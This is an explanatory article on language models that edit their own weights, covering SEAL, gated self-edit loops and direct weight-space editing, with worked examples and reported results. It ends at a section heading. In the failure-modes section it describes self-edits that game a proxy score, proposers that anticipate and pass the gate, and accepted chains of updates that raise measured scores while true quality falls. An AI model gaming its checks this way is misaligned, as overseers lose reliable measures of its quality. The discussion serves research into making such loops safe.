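# Self-edits and outer checks in self-improving language models: how the two loops work and what keeps repeated updates stable

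## What are the two loops, and what does each one decide?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Everything it can do depends on its weights, typically billions of numbers that each give the strength of one connection between two nodes of the network. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. Developers normally stop adjusting them before they release a model, so a fact that a user mentions today is gone when the same user opens a new conversation. MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* starts from this limitation.

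Several research groups let a language model help change its own weights. The model produces a *self-edit*, which may be text to train on, settings for the training, or new values for the weights. An *inner loop* applies the self-edit to produce a changed model. An *outer loop* measures the changed model and uses the result either to train the model to write better self-edits or to decide whether to keep the change. A system may do only one of these, and evidence that it does one well is not evidence about the other.

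### How a self-edit reaches the weights

Most self-edits take effect through supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on example texts. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, the direction to shift the weights to make the example more probable, and moves them slightly that way. The learning rate sets the size of the step, and the number of epochs is the number of passes through the examples. Raising either one tends to make the model learn the new text more thoroughly, but also increases the risk that it forgets what it knew before.

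Shifting every weight of a large model is expensive, and an outer loop may have to try hundreds of changes. Many systems therefore use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021) and which Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calls the leading method of its kind. It replaces a weight matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + BA

where W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is far smaller than d or k. Take a square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than one per cent as many. Training changes B and A and leaves W₀ fixed. B starts at zero, so at the outset the model behaves exactly as before.

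Storing the sum W₀ + BA keeps the change, and subtracting BA undoes it. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one adapted model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. This suits an outer loop well because each attempted change is a small file that the loop can attach, test and discard. But a low-rank update can still have a large effect on behaviour, and the ranks of merged updates can add up, so a hundred updates of rank 16 can together have a rank of 1,600.

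In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), the model writes a program that constructs B and A directly instead of learning them through fine-tuning.

### One round, with invented numbers

The *incumbent* is the version of the model in use at round t, and θₜ denotes all of its weights. Each round has four steps.

1. The incumbent, in its role as *proposer*, reads some context C (a passage, a few solved problems, its own failed answers) and produces a self-edit e.
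2. The inner loop applies the self-edit and yields a *candidate*, θ′ = U(θₜ, e). The letter U stands for whatever does the applying, usually fine-tuning.
3. The outer loop gives both models the same test problems τ and computes the measured gain, g = ŝ(θ′) − ŝ(θₜ).
4. The outer loop uses g to produce θₜ₊₁, the model that enters the next round.

The hat on ŝ marks it as a *proxy score*, which the loop can measure and uses as a stand-in for quality. The score comes from a *verifier*, which judges each answer right or wrong. The verifier may be an answer key, a program, a vote among answers or another model.

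Suppose the context is a water pump manual and the test is 200 questions that the model must answer without seeing the manual. The incumbent θ₀ gets 80 right, or 40%. It writes three self-edits, and the inner loop applies each one to a separate copy of θ₀.

| Self-edit | Right answers | Measured gain | If the outer loop trains the proposer | If the outer loop selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: list of facts that follow from the manual | 92 of 200 | +6 points | reward 1, candidate discarded | candidate becomes θ₁ |
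| B: loose paraphrase of the manual | 78 of 200 | −1 point | reward 0, candidate discarded | candidate discarded |
| C: questions with answers | 84 of 200 | +2 points | reward 1, candidate discarded | candidate discarded |

The first three steps, and the numbers they produce, are the same whichever job the outer loop has. The two kinds of system differ only in step 4.

### An outer loop that trains the proposer

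Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error: the model produces an output, a procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that well-rewarded outputs become more likely. Here the output is the self-edit, and the reward depends on how the candidate did:

θₜ₊₁ = T(θₜ, C, e, r), with r = 1 if g > 0 and r = 0 otherwise.

T is the training step, and the candidate θ′ does not appear in it. The system uses the candidate only to obtain a score and does not need it afterward. The best-known example is SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) present in *Self-Adapting Language Models*.

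SEAL uses supervised fine-tuning twice, which makes it easy to misread. In the pump example, the inner loop would fine-tune θ₀ on the sentences of edit A to put facts about the pump into the weights. The outer loop would go back to θ₀ and fine-tune it to *write* texts like A and C when given a manual, which produces θ₁. θ₁ should write better study material, but it may still answer only about 40% of the pump questions. It may also have learned some facts about the pump as a by-product, since edits A and C contain them.

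In SEAL's training algorithm, the next model comes from the reinforcement-learning update of the old one. Zhang and Li likewise describe SEAL as discarding the adapted weights after each episode. MIT News describes the model as memorizing the best study sheet once it has found it, which fits how somebody might use the trained proposer later, but not how the algorithm trains it.

### An outer loop that selects

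A selecting outer loop is a *gate*, a rule that accepts or rejects the candidate:

θₜ₊₁ = θ′ if g > m, and θₜ₊₁ = θₜ otherwise.

The margin m may be zero. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) defines the gate more generally as a function V(p, q) that returns 1 to approve replacing agent p with agent q and 0 to refuse, and requires that it always halt with an answer. The gate can err by blocking a real improvement or by keeping a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, which is a *false acceptance*. The Gödel machine, an older theoretical design, accepts a rewrite of itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Present systems use a measurement instead of a proof.

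In each generation of Zhang and Li's system, eight independent sessions of the current model produce one candidate each, and the gate merges the candidate with the largest strictly positive gain. If no candidate has a positive gain, the current model stays, as happened in the last of their five generations. The merged model then writes the next round of edits, but no step rewards it for writing them well. Later sessions can look up how earlier edits did at the gate, so the proposals may improve with experience, but the model gets that experience through its prompt.

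Once the gate has used the 200 pump questions to pick edit A out of three, A's score on those questions slightly overstates how good it is, because A may have come first partly by luck. An unbiased estimate needs a *held-out set*, which is a set of problems used neither to make the update nor to choose it. Zhang and Li therefore keep three separate sets of 500 problems. The model studies its own answers on one, the gate uses another, and the third gives a score that never goes back into the loop.

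Who decides can also vary. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), the model itself chooses whether to submit an edit. In one version of the experiment, it does so after a single check on problems it cannot read. A submitted edit replaces the model in use, but every session starts again from the original weights. An accepted update is therefore always U(θ₀, e) rather than U(θₜ, e), so eight sessions yield at most eight alternatives to θ₀, not a chain of updates. *Self-WSP* (2026), in which a model with 0.8 billion weights edits itself, describes the opposite arrangement in its prompt: "Adopted weights generate your next decision."

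### Why a good proposer may still ruin the model

Training the proposer maximizes a quantity that one can write out:

J(θ) = the average of r(U(θ, e), τ) over tasks (C, τ) and over the self-edits e that θ writes for C.

U occurs in it once. Every reward comes from a single edit, applied to a model that carries no earlier edits from the series, and tested on the problems that belong to that edit. Keeping k edits in a row gives a different object,

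θ⁽ᵏ⁾ = U(… U(U(θ, e₁), e₂) …, eₖ),

and the natural question about it is how θ⁽ᵏ⁾ does on the earlier tasks τ₁, τ₂ and so on, and on everything the model could do before the first edit. No term of J contains any of these scores.

Edits that earn the same reward can have very different effects on passages learned earlier. For example, two hypothetical proposers both write edits that raise accuracy on the current passage from 40% to 46%. They earn the same reward, so reward training can't favor either one. The first proposer's edits don't affect other passages, but each of the second's edits also lowers accuracy on every passage learned earlier by 3 points. After ten edits in a row, the first proposer's model still scores 46% on the first passage. The second proposer's model has lost 3 points nine times and scores 19%, well below the original 40%.

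Once a system has merged e₁, the changed model θ⁽¹⁾ writes e₂, and that edit is applied to the changed weights. Zweiger and colleagues observe that the reward for a self-edit depends on the model's weights when the edit is written. Rewards from an older version of the model may therefore go stale, so they collect fresh ones from the current model. For the same reason, an edit that helped θ may not help θ⁽¹⁾. When they applied edits in sequence in a separate test, accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell.

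A gate does constrain the series, within limits. If it uses the same problems in every round, the accepted gains add up exactly:

ŝ(θₜ) − ŝ(θ₀) = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₜ,

where a rejected round counts as zero. In the experiment by Zhang and Li the four accepted gains were 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points, and accuracy on the gate problems duly rose by 2.50. The sum covers that score on those problems and nothing else. A gate that tests each update only on its own new task loses even this much, because the gains then refer to different tests and their sum means nothing.

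### Where such a system can fail

It can fail in the reward, in the decision to accept, and in the accumulation of updates.

The reward fails when a self-edit raises the proxy score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. Suppose that most of the 200 pump questions happen to have the answer "yes". A self-edit that makes the model more likely to say yes will score well without teaching it anything about pumps. A gate would then accept one bad update, but a training outer loop can do more damage because it makes the proposer more likely to write similar edits for every later manual. Moser and colleagues also warn that a proposer that can anticipate the gate may produce whatever passes it.

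A loop can wrongly accept an edit even when its score measures the right thing, because a finite test is noisy. Edit C gained four answers net. If it fixed 12 answers and broke 8, the gain could be chance, since a fair coin tossed 20 times gives 12 or more heads about a quarter of the time. A greedy loop, which keeps whichever edit scores best, will accumulate such chance gains. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found that greedy loops with a 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 3.8 points of held-out accuracy on Banking77, a test of sorting customers' banking queries, when they used 16 or 64 test examples. With 256 examples, they still lost 1.4 points. An average can also hide damage. *SAGE* (2026) studied agents that revise their own skills and not their weights, and found that a gate based only on the mean score accepts edits that permanently break some items while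 fixing more of the others.

Accepted updates can do harm together even when each decision to accept one was defensible. *Forgetting* is the loss of earlier knowledge or skill through later updates, as with the second imaginary proposer. *Drift* is a gradual worsening over a series of updates that each passed the check. A limit on a single update does not automatically hold for a series. Zhang and Li cap each edit to a matrix at one tenth of the matrix's current size (its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so five accepted edits in the same direction could move it by as much as 61% of its original size. Drift can also happen while the score at the gate rises. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the measured score and lowers the true one.

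## How does SEAL train a model to write its own weight updates?

SEAL rewards a model for writing self-edits that help it learn. Zweiger and colleagues at MIT tried it on two kinds of task. In the first, the model reads a passage and writes sentences to train on, so that it can later answer questions about the passage without seeing it. In the second, it looks at a few solved puzzles and chooses the settings for a short training run. Both tasks use the same algorithm and differ only in the form of the self-edit and the test.

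### The algorithm, line by line

SEAL needs a training set of pairs (C, τ), where C is something to learn from and τ is a test with known answers. In the passage task, one round goes like this:

1. The program draws a pair. C is a passage from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension collection built from Wikipedia articles, and τ is the set of roughly five questions that belong to the passage.
2. The model, with weights θₜ, reads C and writes a self-edit e. It does not see τ. The standard prompt asks for "a list of implications derived directly or indirectly from the content".
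3. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and on e, which yields the candidate θ′ = U(θₜ, e). The program treats each line of the list as a separate training text and trains a LoRA adapter of rank 32 for ten epochs.
4. The candidate answers the questions in τ with the passage removed from its prompt.
5. A grader compares the answers with the reference answers, and the program turns the result into a reward r.
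6. The reinforcement-learning step computes θₜ₊₁ from θₜ, e and r.

The last step starts from θₜ, so the next round begins without the adapter that the inner loop trained. The printed algorithm updates the proposer after each self-edit. In the passage experiment, however, one round covers 50 passages, with five self-edits for each. The same θₜ generates all 250 self-edits, and the proposer changes only after the program has scored them all.

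The reward r is 1 if the candidate does better on τ than θₜ, and 0 otherwise. Training maximizes J, the average of r over the training pairs and the self-edits the model writes for them, so it makes helpful self-edits as frequent as possible.

For passages, Zweiger and colleagues use a stricter rule and reward only the best of the five self-edits. In the invented pump manual example, edit A gained six points and edit C gained two. The general rule rewards both equally, but the stricter rule rewards only A, so it takes some account of the size of the gain. But it also keeps one self-edit for each of the 50 passages, apparently even where none of the five helped.

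### Why old rewards go stale

In most reinforcement learning for language models, the reward depends only on the output. If a model correctly answers "42" to an arithmetic problem, that answer stays correct however much the model changes afterward, so a program can store scored answers and reuse them.

A self-edit's reward depends on the model that trains on it, so its value can change between updates. Suppose edit A earned its reward by adding a fact about the pump's pressure limit. The proposer also trains on edit A, so the next model may already know the limit, and training on the same text would then bring no improvement. A change in the weights can also alter how the model responds to a given learning rate or style of sentence.

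Zweiger and colleagues describe this in standard reinforcement learning terms, which distinguish the state of the world from what the learner can observe of it. The state is the pair (C, θ), where C is the passage and θ is the model's current weights, because both determine the reward. The model observes only C, because billions of weights do not fit into a prompt. Since the state includes θ, a reward that an older model earned was earned in a different state.

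The SEAL paper also mentions an alternative in which one model, the teacher, writes the self-edits and another, the student, trains on them. If the student always started from the same weights, the reward for a given text would not change as the teacher improved, so old results would remain usable. SEAL lacks this advantage because it uses a single model for both jobs.

### How ReST-EM trains the proposer

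Zweiger and colleagues first tried two common reinforcement-learning methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how far each update can change the model's behaviour. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares several outputs for the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. The researchers report that training was unstable with these methods but don't say what went wrong. They settled on a simpler method called ReST-EM.

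The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between two steps. In the E-step, the current model writes self-edits and the inner loop tests them. In the M-step, the program discards the self-edits with reward 0 and trains the model on the rest using ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the original prompt as input and the self-edit as the target output.

It is not obvious that imitating good examples maximizes the reward, but a short calculation connects them. Let p_θ(e | C) be the probability that the model writes e after reading C. Changing the weights can affect J in two ways:

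∇J = E[ r · ∇ log p_θ(e | C) ] + E[ ∇r(e, τ, θ) ].

The first term covers changes in what the model writes. The second covers changes in how much the model gains from a given text. Nobody can compute the second term directly, because r jumps between 0 and 1 and is not differentiable. Zweiger and colleagues therefore treat r as a constant, and the term disappears. With N contexts and M self-edits for each, an estimate of what remains is

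∇J ≈ (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ ∇ log p_θ(eᵢⱼ | Cᵢ).

Every self-edit with r = 0 drops out of the sum. For the rest, the formula gives the direction that makes the text more probable, which is also the direction of supervised fine-tuning on it. So fine-tuning on the successful self-edits moves the weights toward a higher reward, at least at first. The two directions match exactly only at θₜ, the weights that produced the rewarded self-edits. In the passage experiment, the M-step goes through 50 examples twice in batches of ten, making ten small updates, and after the first update the weights are no longer at θₜ.

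Dropping the second term also means that SEAL trains the model to write texts it can learn well from with its current weights, but not to learn more from a given text, although that could happen by accident. The M-step discards harmful self-edits rather than training against them, so they become rarer only as the successful ones become more likely.

### What SEAL achieved with passages

For the passage task, Zweiger and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights that had received no further training for following instructions. After two rounds of ReST-EM, they tested it on 200 new passages with 974 questions. For each passage the model wrote a self-edit, trained on it, and answered the questions from memory. In a second test, a single training run covered all 200 passages at once, with five self-edits for each. The first version of the paper, from June 2025, gives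 these accuracies:

| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and self-edits from the untrained proposer | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and text from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and self-edits from the SEAL-trained proposer | 47.0% | 43.8% |

MIT News reports an improvement of nearly 15 percent, which corresponds to the rise of 14.3 percentage points from 32.7% to 47.0%. Only about half of that rise, 7.3 points, comes from the outer loop's two rounds of ReST-EM. Training on the bare passage adds 0.8 points, and also training on implications the model writes before any reinforcement learning adds another 6.2.

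The lead over GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI, is only 0.7 points, or about seven of the 974 questions. If the questions were independent, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it is safer to conclude that the two did equally well. That is still a notable result for a model of this size, but GPT-4.1 had no training for the task and used the standard prompt, which is a poor one.

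Zweiger and colleagues discovered this when they repeated the experiment with four other prompts:

| What the prompt asks for | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of implications (standard) | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| A long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| The passage rewritten in a few different ways | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
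| The passage as questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

Asking for a *long* list raised accuracy by 9.6 points, a larger gain than two rounds of reinforcement learning produced with the standard prompt. With this prompt, the untrained model also beat the 46.3% reached using text that GPT-4.1 wrote from the standard prompt. In the example Zweiger and colleagues give, the self-edits become longer and more detailed as training goes on. ReST-EM may therefore have partly taught the model to write more, which adding a word to the prompt also does.

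The prompt can't account for all of the improvement, since training helped with every prompt. Zweiger and colleagues report gains of roughly 6 to 11 points from training, which matches their figures for four of the five prompts. With the long-list prompt, the gain was only 2.5 points, and accuracy fell slightly in the second round. The best result, 55.6%, came from combining training with the human-written rewriting prompt. That is 15.9 points above the standard prompt before training, but switching to the rewriting prompt supplied 9.7 of those points without any training. Anyone judging a trained proposer should therefore compare it with the best untrained prompt they can find.

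It is unclear how much more training would help. With the standard prompt, Zweiger and colleagues saw diminishing returns after two rounds, and they suggest that the model had quickly settled on a style that breaks the passage into simple facts. Jyothish Pari, one of the two lead authors, was more hopeful in VentureBeat's *Self-improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL*. He thought the quick early gains suggested that more computing power could improve results further, and he proposed trying GRPO in future work. He also pointed to new experiments in which larger models benefited more from SEAL. The team had not yet tested whether a trained proposer works in entirely new domains or with other model architectures.

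Those experiments come from a revised version of the paper, which Zweiger and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025. The single-passage result of 47.0% stayed the same, but the results for 200 passages appear to have changed. SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)*, a secondary summary, lists about 58% for SEAL on that test instead of 43.8%. This figure is unconfirmed, and the comparison with GPT-4.1 may also have changed, so the right-hand column of the first table is provisional. It still supports the narrower point that self-edits from a proposer trained on single passages can be useful when a model learns many passages together.

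Each of these updates, including the run on 200 passages, starts from a model that has not been updated on any earlier passages, so the accuracies do not reflect the forgetting that a series of edits causes.

### What one round costs

Each reward in SEAL is slow to compute because it requires training a model. Other work typically computes a reward with a single pass through a scoring model or a program that checks whether two strings match. SEAL takes 30 to 45 seconds to fine-tune and test a model for each self-edit, so evaluating 250 self-edits one after another would take two to three hours.

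The actual figure is higher because Zweiger and colleagues tested each self-edit three times with different random seeds and averaged the results, since the outcome of a short training run depends partly on chance. That makes 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 inner loops a round, which took about six hours on two H100 graphics processors. The M-step then used 50 of the self-edits, so the program ran 15 fine-tuning jobs for every example it trained the proposer on. The first round's rewards were out of date by the second round, so it had to run another 750.

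Using fewer seeds would save money but make it harder to find the best of five self-edits. With about five questions per passage, one lucky answer raises a candidate's accuracy by about 20 points. The cost grows with the size of the model and the length of the self-edit. The procedure also requires questions and reference answers for every training passage, which most text does not have.

### Choosing the settings for a puzzle

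In the second task, the self-edit consists of training settings instead of new text. Zweiger and colleagues used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that follow the same hidden rule and asks for the output for a new grid. An earlier method, test-time training, makes extra examples by rotating, flipping or resizing the given grids and fine-tunes the model on them before it answers. People had chosen the settings for this method by hand, but SEAL lets the model choose them.

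The self-edit is a short form in which the model switches four kinds of extra examples on or off, chooses whether to train on all of the text or only on the output grids, and picks a learning rate and a number of epochs. The reward is 1 if the model trained with those settings solves the test grid. To keep training short, the program discards settings that would need more than 375 training steps.

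The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion weights and no special training on ARC. It could not have solved most of the puzzles with any settings, so Zweiger and colleagues picked 19 that it could solve with the best settings. They used 11 of these for a single round of training, with 15 self-edits per puzzle. The round took two to three hours on one graphics processor. The trained model then wrote five self-edits for each of the other eight puzzles.

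| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no change to the weights | 0% |
| Self-edits from the untrained proposer | 20% |
| Self-edits from the SEAL-trained proposer | 72.5% |
| Settings chosen by people | 100% |

The 72.5% is the share of self-edits that led to a correct answer (29 of 40), not the share of puzzles solved. It doesn't measure performance on ARC as a whole, because the selection removed the puzzles on which every method would fail. The 100% for the human settings is largely a result of the same selection.

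The jump from 20% to 72.5% is large even for 40 attempts on eight puzzles, so the outer loop clearly taught the model something. It is less clear whether the model learned to fit the settings to each puzzle. The human-designed settings were the same for every puzzle, so a proposer could reach 100% by proposing the same settings every time. Zweiger and colleagues give this as the reason 11 training puzzles are enough. An ordinary search for the settings that work best on those 11 puzzles might therefore do just as well without training a proposer, but they did not compare SEAL with such a search.

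### Letting the model design the format

In both experiments, people decided what a self-edit should look like. The prompt's effect on the passage results suggests that this choice matters a great deal. Leaving out the instruction is not enough to get the model to make this decision well on its own. In the revised SEAL paper, the model received a passage with no instruction and trained on whatever it wrote next. Accuracy fell from 32.7% before this training to 13.8%.

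In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave the model more help. They used a long prompt to explain the purpose of the exercise and ask the model for a template containing the fine-tuning settings and an instruction for turning any passage into training texts. The model could choose the LoRA rank, the learning rate, the number of epochs and three other settings, but it could not change the training method. It then applied its template to each passage.

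They compared four arrangements:

- SEAL's standard prompt for a list of implications.
- SEAL's prompt for rewriting the passage, the best of the human-written ones.
- Templates that the model designed from scratch.
- Templates that the model designed after seeing an archive of the two best and two worst so far, with their scores. At the start, the archive held four formats from the SEAL paper.

In each round, every arrangement produced 15 self-edits for each of 50 passages. When the model used its own templates, the 15 came from five templates with three attempts to apply each. The outer loop kept the two best results per passage and fine-tuned the model to design such templates and apply them well. Cheong and colleagues measured accuracy on 200 other passages. Most of the results have a margin of error of about three points. Round 0 is the model before any training.

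| Round | Implications | Rewriting | Own templates, no archive | Own templates, with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 50.3% | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 46.9% | 27.9% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 43.6% | 28.1% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 36.5% |

Letting the model choose its own format did not help much. Without the archive, the model's templates did about as well as the weaker human prompt. With the archive, they did clearly better than that prompt but never outscored the rewriting prompt. They came close in round 2, partly because the rewriting prompt's score had fallen by almost five points by then.

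The archive's advantage also owes much to prompts that people wrote. Its two best entries were SEAL's prompts for rewriting and for a long list of implications, and no template that the model designed displaced them. The model with the archive ended up combining the two, asking for several paraphrases followed by a list of implications. The model without an archive turned to metaphors, if-then statements and paradoxes, which are not a good way to remember the facts that SQuAD tests. Its prompt had encouraged this by asking for unconventional ideas and telling it to prefer high risks with high rewards.

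The margin of error understates how much chance affects these figures. In each round, the model designed one template for all 200 test passages, so a single unlucky choice could spoil the whole result. This happened in round 0, when the model with the archive chose a learning rate of 0.0015 and 15 epochs, which badly damaged the candidates. Two of its training templates had even higher learning rates. After those two entered the archive as the worst examples, the model proposed more moderate settings and accuracy recovered. The archive therefore helped correct this mistake, although it did not lead to a better format.

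Both versions soon stopped exploring. Cheong and colleagues measured how similar the five training templates in each round were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity of the instructions rose from 0.79 to about 0.92 without the archive and from 0.81 to 0.98 with it. They attribute much of this to ReST-EM. If one template does slightly better than the others on most passages, it supplies most of the examples for the M-step, and the model learns to produce it almost every time. They suggest rewarding novelty explicitly or returning to a gentler form of reinforcement learning, which might be more stable with a model trained to reason.

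The most troubling results are in the rewriting column, where the model had no freedom of format. In the SEAL paper, two rounds of training with this prompt raised accuracy from 49.4% to 55.6%. Here, four rounds lowered it from 50.3% to 40.7%. Overfitting to the training passages can't explain the drop, because accuracy on those passages also fell, from 49.6% to 43.3%. The model got worse at writing self-edits even though the outer loop selected the best ones in every round.

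Cheong and colleagues noticed that the rewritten texts became shorter from round to round. They suspect, based only on this correlation, that a long paraphrase offers more chances to distort a fact, so the selection favours short, safe ones and the model gradually learns to leave things out. Their experiment also differed from SEAL in several ways that could matter. They trained the candidates on the self-edit without the original passage, which might have kept the facts straight. They used Qwen3-8B, a model that had already gone through much reinforcement learning, with settings that Zweiger and colleagues had tuned for Qwen2.5-7B. They also kept two self-edits per passage instead of one and used a different model as the grader. Since they changed all of these at once, their results can't show which change turned SEAL's gain into a loss.

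## Can a model edit its weights directly, without training?

In SEAL and in the experiments by Cheong and colleagues, the model wrote texts or training settings, and gradient descent used them to update the weights. In November 2026, two research groups skipped gradient descent. They had a language model inspect a network's weights with Python code, decide which numbers to change, and write the new values itself. This has worked when a model already had an ability that something specific was blocking. There is little evidence so far that it can teach a model anything new.

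### A large model edits a small one

Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published the first result on 2 November in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the 0.8 billion weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model that often repeats itself endlessly on maths problems. In an initial test, 85 of its 96 answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to IT之家's Chinese news report on the post, *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*.

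For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer in its stack adds its own contribution to those numbers. A direction in the hidden state is a combination of these numbers. Astra could analyse the small model's weights in Python and run the model up to 50 times on practice problems. Astra traced the repetition to a direction that layers 15 and 19 wrote into the hidden state, and weakened that direction by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

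The share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33.1%, which explains most of the gain. The edit let the model finish answers it could already work out. Takehi and colleagues also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, and its accuracy rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian report on the experiment, explains that ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove.

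In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute report on three days spent checking the post. They reproduced its other main results, in which Astra writes tiny game-playing networks from scratch and recognizes from raw weights which game a network plays. None of their four main findings comes from a new run of the Qwen edit, but they cite a critic who found that the edit's gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks each next token. They also note that Takehi and colleagues ran most conditions only once.

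One of their experiments suggests a limit to writing weights directly. They asked Astra to write the weights of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, and its networks got about 50% right. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82%, and ordinary training gets 97%. A short program can play a simple game well, and Astra can translate that program into weights, but nobody can write such a program for recognizing handwriting. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for editing existing networks, found that models also lack the precision to patch a network without damaging its other abilities.

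### What happens in a session

Hindustan Times noted that Astra is thousands of times larger than the models it edited. In the second result, which Fan and colleagues posted two weeks later, a model edited itself. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model with 27 billion weights, its own weights and asked it to change them to get better at competition maths. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication by 26 November, and the work had not been peer reviewed.

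A session begins with a diagnosis, in which the model answers 256 practice problems and a program reports how many answers were right and how many ran out of tokens. In one session with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 18.8% of the answers were right and 80.5% ran out of tokens. Of the answers that finished, 96% were right, so the model lost points mostly by failing to finish.

After that the model works in turns. In each one it writes a few sentences of reasoning and takes one of three actions:

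- **Code.** It runs Python code that can read its weight matrices and save replacements for most of them. The code can't compute gradients or run the network. A session allows 200 such runs.
- **Hidden-state read.** It picks some texts, and the framework, the program that manages the session, runs the network on them and returns the hidden states.
- **Generation.** It picks practice problems, and the framework has the edited weights, the unedited weights or both answer them.

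Each read or generation uses one of 20 forward passes. The edit affects only these test runs, so a bad edit can't impair the reasoning of the model making it. When the session ends, the framework submits whatever edit the model has saved. The model can withdraw by leaving no edit saved.

The framework also supplies a helper function that replaces a matrix W with

W − α u uᵀ W.

Here W is a matrix through which a layer writes into the hidden state, u is a direction of length one, and α is a number that the model chooses. For an input x, the layer would normally write Wx, and uᵀWx is the amount of it that lies along u. After the edit, this amount is

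uᵀ(W − α u uᵀ W)x = (1 − α) uᵀWx,

because uᵀu = 1. Everything at right angles to u stays the same. In words, the helper makes the layer write less of one chosen thing: 5% less if α is 0.05, and none of it if α is 1. The change has rank one, so one could store it as the smallest possible LoRA update, with B = −αu and A = uᵀW.

To find a useful u, the model can average its hidden states separately over answers that finished and answers that ran out of tokens, then take the difference. However, u may not cause the long answers. Harder problems probably take longer, so u may partly reflect difficulty.

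### The paired test

When the model asks for answers from both sets of weights, the framework gives them the same problems with the same random seeds. Suppose there are m problems with n answers each. For problem i, let dᵢ be the share of correct answers with the edit minus the share without it. The test reports the average change and its standard error:

δ̂ = (1/m) Σ dᵢ,  SE = √( Σ (dᵢ − δ̂)² / (m(m − 1)) ).

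In one test, the edited and unedited models each answered the same 39 problems three times. Only the edited model was right in 14 of the 117 pairs of answers, and only the unedited model was right in 4, for a net gain of 10 answers, or 8.5 percentage points. Because both models had the same problems, a difference in difficulty can't be mistaken for an effect of the edit. The standard error is calculated over problems rather than answers because answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together.

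The shared seeds only partly control for randomness, because even two runs of identical weights with the same seed begin alike and then diverge. A single answer that changes from wrong to right therefore doesn't prove that an edit helped. But if the edit had no effect, changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong would be equally likely, so a clear surplus in one direction is evidence that it had one.

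### When the model alone decides

Fan and colleagues used two protocols. In the first, the model alone decided whether to submit its edit.

The model's first session allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer, which made each test slow, and it used only seven forward passes before time ran out. The model found that its hidden states recurred every 32 tokens in a looping answer. It compared that answer with a finished one to get a direction, then removed half of that direction from ten matrices. The edit helped on ten looping problems that the model had picked itself but made almost no difference on a broader set of thirty. The model then tried to withdraw the edit, but the code for this was in its last message, which the framework did not run, so the edit stayed on file. Fan and colleagues count the session as a withdrawal, but in a live system the same mistake would have put a rejected edit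 into use.

The second session had the 4,096-token limit, so tests were faster and the model ran 15 of them. It first edited layers 56 and 48, where finished and unfinished answers differed strongly, but this mostly made things worse. It then tried layer 8, estimated a direction from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, and removed 5% of it from two matrices. This edit did better in three paired tests, so the model submitted it.

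Across the 39 practice problems in those tests, accuracy had risen from 22.4% to 29.6%. On 490 problems that no session had seen, with eight answers each, it rose only from 57.2% to 58.3%, which narrowly passes the significance test that Fan and colleagues had fixed in advance (p = 0.038). The gain probably shrank because the model had used the same practice problems to find the edit, and because the final evaluation allowed 16,384 tokens, which left fewer unfinished answers for the edit to fix.

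*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a model may find a successful edit through search rather than understanding. The second session fits that description fairly well. This doesn't matter much if the gate tests the result on fresh problems, but a long search gives the model more chances to find an edit that passes the model's own tests by luck.

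### When the framework checks the edit first

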